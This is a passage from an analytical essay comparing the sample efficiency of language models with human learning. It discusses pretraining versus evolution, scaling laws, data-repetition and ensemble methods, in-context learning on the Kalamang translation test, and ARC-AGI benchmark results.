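The compressed networks started with some skill at recognising the photographs, but from there they improved no faster than ordinary networks that had reached the same score by training. Results on new tasks were mixed. A network built for handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a blank one. A network built for photographs learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the data instead of 20, but copying all the parameters of an uncompressed network worked equally well.

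### Comparing pretraining with evolution

In an interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that pretraining lies somewhere between human learning and human evolution. People get many of their priors from evolution, he said, whereas language models start from random parameters and must learn theirs from text. He placed in-context learning between people's long-term and short-term learning. He acknowledged that the difference in sample efficiency is real and that he couldn't fully explain it, but guessed that it probably doesn't matter.

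Zador wrote in 2019 that training a network on labelled examples does what evolution and learning together do in animals, so "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning".

Patel asked why companies spend so much on teaching models to use particular programs such as Slack if pretraining fills the role of evolution and models can then learn during use. Amodei answered that the aim is broad competence, not a list of skills. He compared this training to that of GPT-2, which learned from a much wider range of text than GPT-1 and became better at kinds of text it had not specifically trained on. This supports training on many tasks, but it doesn't explain why a model needs so many examples of each.

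The comparison between pretraining and evolution also fails because the two pass on different amounts and kinds of information. A pretrained model keeps all its parameters when it moves to post-training, whereas a baby inherits at most 750 megabytes of genetic information. Pretraining may have to replace some of what evolution supplied, but it also teaches a great deal that evolution could not have, such as algebra, contract law and computer code, which did not affect our distant ancestors' survival.

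### Skills too recent for evolution

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, based an argument on this last point in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He accepts that evolution helped people a lot with seeing, hearing and moving, because their ancestors needed those abilities for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and neither existed until recently. He concludes that people may simply have "better machine learning, period".

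Driving is also recent, but Sutskever allows that evolution might explain the visual recognition it requires. He remembers being able to recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, after seeing little of the world beyond his parents' house. He also includes language among the skills that evolution probably doesn't explain, though he relies more on mathematics and programming. Many linguists would disagree about language, which is much older than the other two.

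He gives no figures for how much data a person needs to learn mathematics or programming. Children spend years on arithmetic and algebra, with teachers and textbooks, and many never become good at them. Even so, a student works through thousands of problems, which is far less mathematics than the billions of tokens in a large training corpus.

The usual reply is that people learn new skills by reusing old abilities. Programming draws on language, memory and planning, and evolution could have improved all three before anyone wrote a program. These abilities may be flexible enough to reuse because, as Zador argues, a small genome favours wiring rules that work for many purposes. Consistent with this, the parts of the cortex that handle sight and hearing have similar wiring.

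This reply is compatible with much of what Sutskever believes. Algebra is too recent for evolution to have supplied specific knowledge of it, but evolution could still have supplied an unusually good general way of learning, which genes have room for. For premise 3, it matters whether people's advantage is mostly knowledge or mostly method. A machine could acquire missing knowledge from more data, though this would take more resources. A better method would be the kind of missing ingredient the argument needs, and once somebody found it, it might reduce the data needed for every task.

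Reusing prior knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because pretrained models also have a lot of it. A model that has read millions of programs starts learning a new programming language with more relevant knowledge than evolution gave anyone. Patel likewise argues that even if pretraining only makes up for what evolution gave humans, the model should need little additional data afterward.

### What players know before they start

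Video games are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and experimenters can easily change how a game looks without changing how it works. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, collects a key and opens a door. They also made versions that hid familiar cues or contradicted people's usual assumptions. A different group of 120 people played each version.

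| Change to the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Whole game turned on its side | about 3 |
| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space filled with patterns resembling platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as enemies drawn as coins | 6.1 |
| Patterned space, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 |
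| Decoy blocks hiding where the objects were | 7.7 |
| All these visual cues about objects hidden | 20 |

In the original game, almost everyone went for the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people reached the key first. With all the cues hidden, players moved around almost at random and died 40 times on average, versus about three in the original. So many people gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay to keep them playing. Because of these dropouts and a 30-minute time limit, the average time of 20 minutes may understate the difficulty.

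The full game was too hard for the learning programs of the time. In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when the objects had unfamiliar textures. An agent that earned extra reward for exploring needed about 4 million in both cases, which is about 1,300 times as many as people needed with the usual textures and 600 times as many with the unfamiliar ones. If hiding all the cues, not only the textures, had slowed people 11-fold, as it did in the full game, the agent would have needed about 120 times as many.

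By that rough calculation, visual knowledge accounts for about one of the three orders of magnitude. The other two are not necessarily due to a better way of learning. Even in the hardest version, players knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that games have goals. When the researchers reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they found the game extremely hard to finish, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The agent also dates from 2017, before most of the improvements that cut the practice needed for Atari games several hundredfold.

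Dubey and colleagues' experiment cannot separate the effects of evolution from those of experience. People have to learn what a key is for, but infants as young as two months expect objects to move as connected wholes. The cues that mattered most to players were generally those that infants pick up earliest, which is consistent with either inborn expectations or very early learning.

Prior knowledge also hurts performance when it is wrong. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around the two figures. The players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

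A machine can learn quickly when people build in the right knowledge by hand. A commenter on Knoche's essay argued that ordinary learning methods come close to human speed once they have human priors, citing Tsividis and colleagues' 2021 program, which has hand-built concepts of objects and rules. Another commenter objected that the program doesn't use deep learning. The result shows how valuable the concepts are, but the problem of getting them into a neural network remains.

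### Installing priors in a network

Several groups have tried to do this for language, with modest results.

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to give a network a preference for simple rules. They generated artificial languages, making simpler ones more likely. In each of 25,000 rounds, they trained a copy of the network on one language, tested it on new strings from that language, and adjusted the original network's starting parameters so that later copies would do better. The finished network learned 56 test languages about as well as a program with a built-in preference for simplicity, and much better than ordinary networks.

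Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, reply that the method supplies a good starting point but no lasting preference. When they trained the network for longer on each test language, it began to memorise the examples and did worse on new strings. They also tested it on a language in which each string is a run of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. After training on ten strings with at most four *a*s, the network could tell where a string should end for up to 51 *a*s, but not beyond. After training on 100,000 strings, it could do so only up to 45, whereas the program with the built-in preference had learned the rule for any length.

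Going from 4 to 51 with ten examples is impressive, so the starting point did reduce the data needed. But the network had not learned to count, and more examples didn't help.

Other researchers train models briefly on artificial data before ordinary pretraining, a step they call pre-pretraining. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used grids whose cells change step by step according to a rule that depends on their neighbours. To predict the next step, a model has to infer the rule from earlier steps. Pre-pretraining on 164 million tokens of this data improved later language modelling by up to 6% and made training up to 1.6 times faster. It even worked better than pre-pretraining on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

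In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026) took their prior from Chomsky's theory that children are born with constraints on grammar. Their artificial data consisted of wordless structures in which phrases combine, agree and move as the theory describes. A model that began with 500 steps of this data needed 29% fewer training steps in total to match an ordinary model's error. However, its score on the BLiMP grammar test did not improve, and training first on sequences of matching brackets, which are not based on linguistic theory, saved just as many steps.

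Even these savings may be overestimates. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and got a 5.4% improvement. Changing the scale of some of the random numbers from which training starts then improved the ordinary model by 9% on its own, and the grids' advantage disappeared. They also found that restarting the training schedule after a first phase of ordinary text worsens the result. Earlier studies did this in their comparison runs, which made artificial data look better.

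With the same total compute, pre-pretraining on artificial data never beat training on ordinary text alone at predicting language, even when the models had only 100 million tokens of text and had to go through them repeatedly. Tests during training suggested that this was because the models began to lose what they had learned from the artificial data as soon as the real text started. Mixing the artificial data in throughout training prevented this loss but did not significantly improve the models' language.

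All these savings are tiny compared with the efficiency gap. Closing a 10,000-fold gap would take about 20 savings of 1.6-fold multiplied together. The artificial priors are also crude guesses, so their weakness doesn't show that a better prior would fail. Stern and colleagues did find a benefit when they added the artificial phase to training on 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, about as much language as a child hears. The benefit had disappeared by a billion tokens, probably because the models could learn the same things from the text.

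## Whether bigger models and better training are closing the gap

Artificial data has so far done little to reduce the amount of text developers need. Enlarging the network or training harder on the same text reduces it more. Premise 3 depends partly on whether these reductions combined could ever match human efficiency. A scaling law allows a rough calculation of how much network size could contribute.

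### The scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of unseen text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra error from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra error from having too little text. The constants come from the fit.

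The last two terms shrink slowly. If b is 0.366, doubling the text reduces the data term by about 22%, and reducing it to a tenth of its size takes about 540 times as much text.

Now let N grow without limit and reduce D so that the loss stays the same. The parameter term disappears, so the data term can grow to fill its place. If r is the parameter term divided by the data term at the start, the data term can grow by a factor of 1 + r, and the saving is

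$$\frac{D_{\text{before}}}{D_{\text{after}}} = (1 + r)^{1/b}$$

The value of r depends on how the developer divided training compute between parameters and text. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so using 1% more parameters and 1% less text takes about the same compute. In a compute-optimal model, no such swap lowers the loss, so a times the parameter term equals b times the data term, and r = b/a.

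The original constants contain an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the formula with those constants fitted them poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early, and they had also rounded the constants in print. The table uses their unrounded constants and the corrected ones. Its last two rows are for a small model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is far more text than is compute-optimal.

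| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Saving for a compute-optimal model | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold |
| Saving for the small model | 78-fold | 166-fold |
| Tokens the small model's loss would still require | 190 billion | 90 billion |

Patel uses the compute-optimal case to argue that size cannot explain human efficiency. He estimates that infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about ten, while people are thousands to millions of times more efficient. His factor of ten is slightly too high for that case, but far too low for a small model trained on much more text than is compute-optimal. Companies often train such models because they are cheap to run. The extra text makes up for the model's small size, so a larger model could need much less of it.

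Even then, most of the gap would remain. A 13-year-old who has heard 100 million words has received about 130 million tokens. The 90 to 190 billion tokens in the last row are about 700 to 1,400 times as many.

### Would a brain-sized model learn like a person?

Knoche argues that the brain's size helps explain its sample efficiency. Lifespan limits how much data a person can receive, while evolution could add synapses, though these required more food. The brain therefore ended up with an enormous number of adjustable connections and very little data. This would be a very inefficient way to use a fixed amount of compute, but it makes sense when data are scarce. Knoche treats size as one of several factors and does not claim that it alone closes the gap.

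If one synapse equals one parameter, the brain's 150 trillion synapses make it only 15 to 30 times bigger than frontier models. Patel puts these models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, and Knoche cites a rumour of 10 trillion for one of the largest, Claude Mythos. Growing a compute-optimal model from 5 trillion to 150 trillion parameters would cut the training data it needs by a little under fivefold, with either set of constants.

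The same formula can be applied to a network at human scale, with 150 trillion parameters and trained once on the 100 million words a 13-year-old has encountered. It should predict text about as well as a network smaller than GPT-2, with a few tens of millions of parameters, trained on about a billion tokens. On this calculation, adding parameters to current models would not make them learn like people.

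Patel goes further and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. The formula alone cannot establish that, because it compares models at equal loss. Knoche notes that language models were already better than people at predicting the next token in 2022. No person reaches a frontier model's loss, however much they read, so people can't be placed on the curve. The efficiency gap concerns skills such as following an argument, which a learner might acquire without predicting web pages especially well.

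The brain is also far outside the range of the data. Hoffmann and colleagues' largest models had just over 16 billion parameters, and the brain has about 9,000 times as many synapses. Their smallest training set was 5 billion tokens, far more than a 13-year-old has heard. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula failed only for five runs, each with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and left those runs out of their main fit. A 13-year-old's ratio is far lower, at about one token heard for every million synapses.

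Extrapolations can differ greatly even when the formula is right. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for constants that fit existing training runs at least as well as those from the standard method, then extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. On four sets of runs, the alternatives differed 14- to 146-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of that spread came from imperfect fitting, but in an artificial example two almost perfect fits still differed 75-fold.

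The formula itself may need changing. It assumes that the benefit of extra parameters does not depend on the amount of text. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, measured losses across two large grids of training runs and found that the two do interact. Their version raises the sum of the parameter and data terms to a power k:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}\right)^k$$

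This reduced prediction errors, often by more than half, especially for models with very unbalanced amounts of text and parameters. The exponent k cancels when comparing two models with the same loss, so the saving is still (1 + r)^(1/b), with new values of a and b. For a compute-optimal model, Videau and colleagues' constants give savings between 2.6-fold and 8.6-fold. The original formula, fitted to the same two full grids, gives 8-fold and 14-fold. These results support Patel's claim that different constants would not change the nature of the result.

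Experiments with about as much text as a person hears also support him. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained networks repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. With the usual settings, a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted, learning details of its training text that did not carry over to new text. This contradicts the formula, in which extra parameters always help.

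With stronger safeguards against overfitting, larger networks again did better, but the gains soon levelled off. The 1.4-billion-parameter network did as well as ordinary training would with 2.09 times as much text. Extrapolating from four network sizes, Kim and colleagues estimate that infinitely many parameters would raise this multiple only to 2.29. A brain-sized network trained this way would therefore need only about 9% less text than the 1.4-billion-parameter one.

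These results apply to transformers trained in familiar ways, and the brain is not a transformer. It is also unclear how many parameters a synapse is worth. Knoche cites a 2021 study that needed an artificial network five to eight layers deep to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, which suggests that counting synapses underestimates the brain. Byrnes replies that much of a neuron's detail may do nothing useful. For comparison, engineers describe a transistor with a 22-parameter physical model, although a computer only needs it to be on or off. Byrnes grants that the view of the brain as a 100-trillion-parameter language model "hangs together", but he rejects it, partly because cortical circuits look nothing like transformer layers.

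Someone may soon be able to test the idea directly. One commenter on Knoche's essay expects that in three to five years there will be widely available data centres that can handle models with a quadrillion parameters, several times the brain's synapse count.

### Getting more from the same text

Developers can also keep the text fixed and use more compute on it, most simply by training on it several times. A single pass changes the parameters only slightly for each example, so the model can learn more from the same example on the next pass. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes through a text are nearly as useful as the same amount of new text, after which the benefit falls off quickly. Each pass takes as much compute as a pass through new text, so a developer can use little more than a quarter as much text without needing more compute.

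Kim and colleagues combined repetition with weight decay and ensembling. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, which makes the network less likely to memorise details. Their largest networks worked best with about 30 times the usual weight decay. Ensembling trains several networks from different random starting parameters and averages their predictions. A single network tends to use only some of the useful patterns in a text, and networks with different starting parameters use different ones.

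Kim and colleagues found that five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each matched what the ordinary training method would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. Their headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many networks of infinite size. They found savings of about fivefold at each of the four amounts of text they tried, up to 1.6 billion tokens.

Training the ensemble takes about 11,000 times as much compute as training a single network of the usual size for one pass over the data. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 200 million tokens call for a network with 10 million parameters. Each of the five networks in the ensemble has 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times as many, and makes about 16 passes under Kim and colleagues' rule for ensembles (140 × 16 × 5 ≈ 11,000). Running the ensemble also takes more compute, since every network has to process every token.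 Distillation reduces this compute by training a smaller model on text that the ensemble generates. A single 300-million-parameter model trained this way kept 83% of the benefit of eight networks of that size.

Kim and colleagues also tested their methods on a pretrained 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training eight copies on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. The ensemble averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a model trained in the standard way on all 73 billion tokens. They report this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but the standard settings used data inefficiently. On the 4 billion tokens, using fewer examples in each update raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5% before they repeated the data or combined models.

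*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) likewise finds that training on repeated text works better with smaller batches, the groups of examples used for each update. It also recommends cutting and joining the documents differently on every pass, so that the model gets new sequences from the same text. Small batches are inconvenient for companies, which usually train faster by spreading large batches over many chips.

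The largest published reductions in training data come from NanoGPT Slowrun, a challenge to train the best language model on 100 million tokens with practically unlimited compute. Those tokens amount to about 75 million words, as many as an average child has heard by age 11 at Frank's rate. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* reported that an ensemble of ten networks, with 1.8 billion parameters each and 18 billion in total, matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much data.

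Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) had raised the saving to 12.9-fold by June, in *q0*. Training a network from scratch for each member of an ensemble is wasteful, so they collect many members from each training run. Within a run, the size of each update starts large, shrinks until the network settles, and then jumps again to push the network towards a different solution. They save a copy of the network each time it settles.

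Each copy also learns from the one before it. The text shows only which word came next, but the previous copy gives a probability for every possible word. If the next word in the text is "sofa", for example, the previous copy may also give "couch" a high probability, which teaches the new copy that the two words are interchangeable. Finally, the method uses a small amount of separate text to choose how much weight each copy gets. Some copies that predict badly on their own get a large weight because they are right where others are wrong.

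| Passes through the text | Method | Data saving |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | Ensemble of eight separate networks | about 10-fold |
| 256 | q0 | about 12-fold |
| 960 | q0 | about 12.9-fold |

Making nearly four times as many passes over the data increased the saving by less than 8%. The longest run processed 96 billion tokens, counting repeats, to match an ordinary model trained on about 1.3 billion. These savings are not comparable with the fivefold saving Kim and colleagues reported, because the baseline Kim and colleagues used already included repetition and the best network size. Multiplying the Slowrun figure by the scaling law's saving from size would count the benefit of size twice, because Slowrun's networks are already hundreds of times larger than the usual rule recommends for so little text.

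Mandal and colleagues also report an average 16-fold saving on tests of knowledge and reasoning. But the model correctly answered only 49% of the questions on ARC-Easy, a school science test on which guessing would score about 25%. Judging by GPT-3, the gap is about four orders of magnitude, and a 13-fold saving closes about one of them.

Another approach is to have a model generate more training text. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) searched a corpus for pairs of related documents and trained a model to generate one document in each pair from the other. To do this well, the model has to identify what the two have in common. The model then generated new documents to add to the corpus. Ordinary pretraining learns how words within a document relate to one another, and this method adds relationships between documents.

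The researchers compared the method with repeating the corpus 20 times. According to Knoche, the new documents brought up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have brought. This 60% is a share of the gain in accuracy, so it does not mean the method needs 12 times less data. The main training runs used the same number of tokens, but the search, training the writer and writing the documents took extra compute. The larger experiment started from 50 billion tokens, so the method has worked on far more text than a child hears, but nobody knows whether it would work on as little as a child hears.

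Changes to the network's design save less data. *Attention Latent Feedback* (November 2026) describes a transformer that reuses some of its computation on the previous token when it processes the next one. An ordinary network of the same size needs 38% more tokens to match it. The new design takes 25% more compute to train, and a developer with plenty of text would do about as well training a bigger ordinary network with the same compute.

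### Paying for data with compute

Nearly all these methods save data by using more compute, and Knoche expects this to continue as developers use up the easy improvements. Byrnes has guessed that training a human-level AI from scratch will take something like one consumer gaming chip. Because of this trend, Knoche thinks it would take at least a thousand times as much compute, and that governments could therefore still control dangerous training runs by controlling access to large numbers of chips.

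Byrnes replies that he based his guess mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, and only slightly on sample efficiency. He also considers repeated passes over the same data and similar tricks "somewhat off-topic" for comparing machines with people, although useful when data is scarce.

The experiments support Knoche only weakly. Kim and colleagues and the Slowrun entrants tested what they could gain with no limit on compute, so they had no reason to look for methods that use less of it. Their results show that more compute can improve sample efficiency somewhat, but not whether a better learning rule could achieve the same improvement with less compute.

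### Is sample efficiency improving over time?

Studies of algorithmic progress often estimate how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance, rather than how much less data. Compute is proportional to model size (N) times the amount of training data (D), so if both shrink by the same factor, a k-fold saving in compute is only a √k-fold saving in data. A 100-fold saving in compute, for example, would cut the data tenfold. Many improvements, such as faster code for multiplying matrices, save no data.

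*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes gains of this kind in another contest, where the aim is to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Several changes cut about a second from the training time through better code. Another built each update from at least 16 documents per chip, using at most the first 2,048 tokens of each. This made the updates more consistent but left the rest of any long document unused, which is a drawback when text is scarce.

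Better data can also be mistaken for better learning. A model trained on carefully chosen text may need fewer tokens than an older one trained on a rough sample of the web, even if the learning method is the same. Patel thinks better data explains most of the recent progress.

Patel's view is reasonable but unproven. Testing it would require training models with the methods of different years on the same text and measuring how much text each needed to reach the same skill. No published series does this for frontier models. Companies change the text, network size and training method together, and many do not disclose even the number of tokens.

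Smaller experiments do hold the data fixed. In these, Atari agents and BabyLM models made large early gains but have improved only modestly since. Slowrun's data efficiency had risen tenfold by March 2026, then rose by less than a third more by June. All of these experiments are far below frontier scale, and none has approached human efficiency across a broad range of skills.

Until recently, developers had little reason to make training more data-efficient. Knoche points out that web text was plentiful, so the cheapest way to improve a model was usually to find more of it. But Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute companies use for pretraining grows fourfold. To keep models compute-optimal, a developer whose compute grows fourfold needs about twice as much text each year. If text were already running short, a 13-fold saving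 in data would cover less than four years of that growth, and the extra passes over the data would use up much of the new compute.

Investors are now funding companies such as Flapping Airplanes and Flourish to look for more sample-efficient methods. Few people have worked directly on the problem for long, so more money and effort may lead to larger gains than the early results. Q Labs says its first tenfold improvement in data efficiency took only a few weeks.

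## Learning a new task after pretraining

Pretraining takes a large amount of text, but developers don't repeat it for every new task. A pretrained model can learn a task from its prompt, often from a handful of examples, while its parameters stay fixed. Developers can also train the model further on examples and rewards, which often takes thousands of examples.

### Learning from the prompt

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), made in-context learning famous. Previously, adapting a language model to a task usually meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3 got about a third of three-digit additions right when the prompt contained only the question, and about 80% when the prompt also included 50 solved examples. Given the definition of an invented word, it could use the word in a sensible sentence.

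The mechanism is attention, which lets each token in a transformer draw information from earlier ones. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic traced one simple form of it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Suppose a story mentions "Captain Ibarra". An attention unit in an early layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so "Ibarra" is marked as coming after "Captain". When "Captain" appears again, a unit in a later layer finds the token with that mark and raises the probability of "Ibarra" as the next word. This lets the model repeat a sequence it may never have seen in training. Some units match tokens more loosely, by meaning or role, so a model can continue a pattern such as an English word followed by its French translation.

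These pairs of units develop only after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues found that they form abruptly, and that in-context learning improves sharply at the same time. They probably form late because neither unit is much use without the other, while simpler methods, such as predicting common words and word pairs, reduce errors from the start. Single-layer networks, which cannot chain two units in this way, never showed the sharp improvement. Disabling the units in small models removed much of their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the pairs form at the same time as in-context learning improves.

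### A language from one book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has almost no written texts, so a model is unlikely to have learned it in pretraining. In the Machine Translation from One Book test, a model receives a 500-page Kalamang grammar, a word list and 375 sentence pairs (*Cartridges*, 2025), and has to translate new sentences. Translations are usually scored with chrF, which ranges from 0 to 100 and measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

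*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports scores for translating from English into Kalamang. An early model scored 45.8, and a linguist who had studied the same materials scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the entire grammar into its prompt, scored 59.1. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) nevertheless write in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* that the models fell short of the human. The two papers may both be right, since 59.1 is the result for one direction of translation on one automatic measure.

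The human score is also an uncertain benchmark. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out that the linguist could learn from the test sentences while translating them, that each translation direction had only 50 short, easy sentences, and that in Google's study the linguist rated both the model's translations and their own.

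Aycock and colleagues then split the book into its example sentences and its explanations, and gave each part to a smaller Gemini model. Their measure, chrF++, also accounts for word order, so these scores are not comparable with the ones above.

| In the prompt | Tokens | Score, English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 11.0 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 |
| The book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 |
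| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 |
| A small set of examples from the book | 800 | 38.9 |
| The whole book, the word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 |

Eight hundred tokens of examples worked better than the whole book. When the examples came with word-by-word glosses, adding all the explanations raised the score by only 0.7 points. A small translation model, trained in the ordinary way on the book's roughly 1,200 sentence pairs, scored within 0.2 points of Gemini with the book. Gemini seems to have matched new sentences to translated ones far more than it applied rules. This may be partly because the book's author wrote it to describe the language to linguists, not to teach it.

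Petty and colleagues show that newer models can follow the rules of an unfamiliar language. They generated pairs of artificial languages with invented vocabularies, put the complete grammar in the prompt and asked for translations without giving any examples. GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammar grew towards the several thousand rules that a human language would need, and also fell when sentences exceeded 20 words. Changing the word order made no difference, but changing the alphabet did, and the model did very badly at writing Hebrew letters with vowel marks. Typical mistakes were choosing the wrong word, inventing one or leaving one untranslated. These are failures to keep track of a large amount of new material, and a person who had read the grammar only once would surely make them too, although nobody gave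 people the same test.

### Is it learning?

After reading the same book, a model scored close to a trained linguist, which is the fairest evidence that models can adapt within a session about as efficiently as people. Neither had learned any Kalamang before, though the linguist had years of schooling and the model had been trained on trillions of tokens. Programmers see something similar when a model correctly uses an interface written that morning after reading only its documentation.

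The GPT-3 paper left open whether the model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one that it learned in training. If it recognises the task, the examples only help it select a skill it already has. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) gave models examples of classification tasks with randomly chosen answers and found that performance hardly dropped. Those answers could not have taught the models the task, so the models evidently used the examples to identify what kind of task it was. Selecting an existing skill cannot explain how GPT-5 translates between languages that did not exist before the experiment, but it may explain much of everyday in-context learning, including the part that looks most impressive.

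People also learn new things largely by recombining old skills, so a model is not inferior for doing the same. The argument about general agents depends on how different a new task can be from the old ones before the method fails, and none of these translation experiments measures that.

The other limit is that in-context learning does not change the model's parameters. After a thousand sentences of Kalamang, the linguist would be faster and better, but the model has to read the book again in each new session. Software can save notes from one session and load them into the next, which works well for facts and procedures that fit in a few pages. It is less clear whether notes could hold what a person learns from a year in a job.

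### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, because enough training data can give a system any fixed skill. He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this efficiency. Each puzzle has a different rule for turning one coloured grid into another. The solver sees a few example pairs and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that a person needs about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle in the first version and about 300 seconds in the harder second version, from 2025.

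*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet et al., 2024) reports that two people who took the first version of the ARC benchmark scored 97% and 98%. For the second version, the ARC Prize Foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that each one was solvable, though a typical person would not necessarily solve them all.

Language models without step-by-step reasoning did very badly on version 1, and the foundation says they still do. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 87.5% using a lot of compute. On version 2, the winner of the foundation's 2025 contest scored 24% at about 20 cents a puzzle. In the contest that ended in December 2026, a system by Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and three other teams passed 85%. Entries had to run offline on modest hardware. Frieder (2026),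 in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four mid-range graphics chips and 12 hours. In that entry, several copies of an open model each write a program that might turn the first grid into the second, test it on the examples and pass it to another copy for revision.

High scores on the first two versions may not reflect learning on the spot. The foundation believes that frontier models have been trained, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of similar puzzles, which developers can easily generate and check by computer. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning used the right colour for each number in the grid, although the prompt had neither listed the colours nor mentioned ARC. A high score from a model trained on a million such puzzles would reflect the kind of skill that Chollet wanted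 to exclude.

#### Counting actions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 that only the organisers can run and another 55 reserved for the contest. People can finish all the games, and most of the games take them only a few minutes.

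The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If a typical first-time human player needs h actions to complete a level and the machine needs a larger number, a, then

$$\text{score for the level} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

and later levels count for more. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. This comes close to measuring the efficiency gap directly, with actions as the unit of data. Squaring makes the gap look larger than it is, though. An average of 1% could mean that a machine needs ten times a person's experience, or that it fails nearly every level.

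*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3 at the benchmark's launch, and that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78% by July. Much of the difficulty came from the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and stores its notes. The official harness kept only the notes the model chose to write down. OpenAI let the same model keep its earlier reasoning and summarise the conversation when it grew too long (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first. Zeng and colleagues went further and had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against everything observed so far and use it to plan. This brought Claude models to about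 99% on the public games without changing their parameters.

Newer models do nearly as well on the games their developers have not seen. The September figures in the table come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the others from Faisal.

| Model | Official harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7%, for $26,000 | 99.9%, for $19,000 |
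| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

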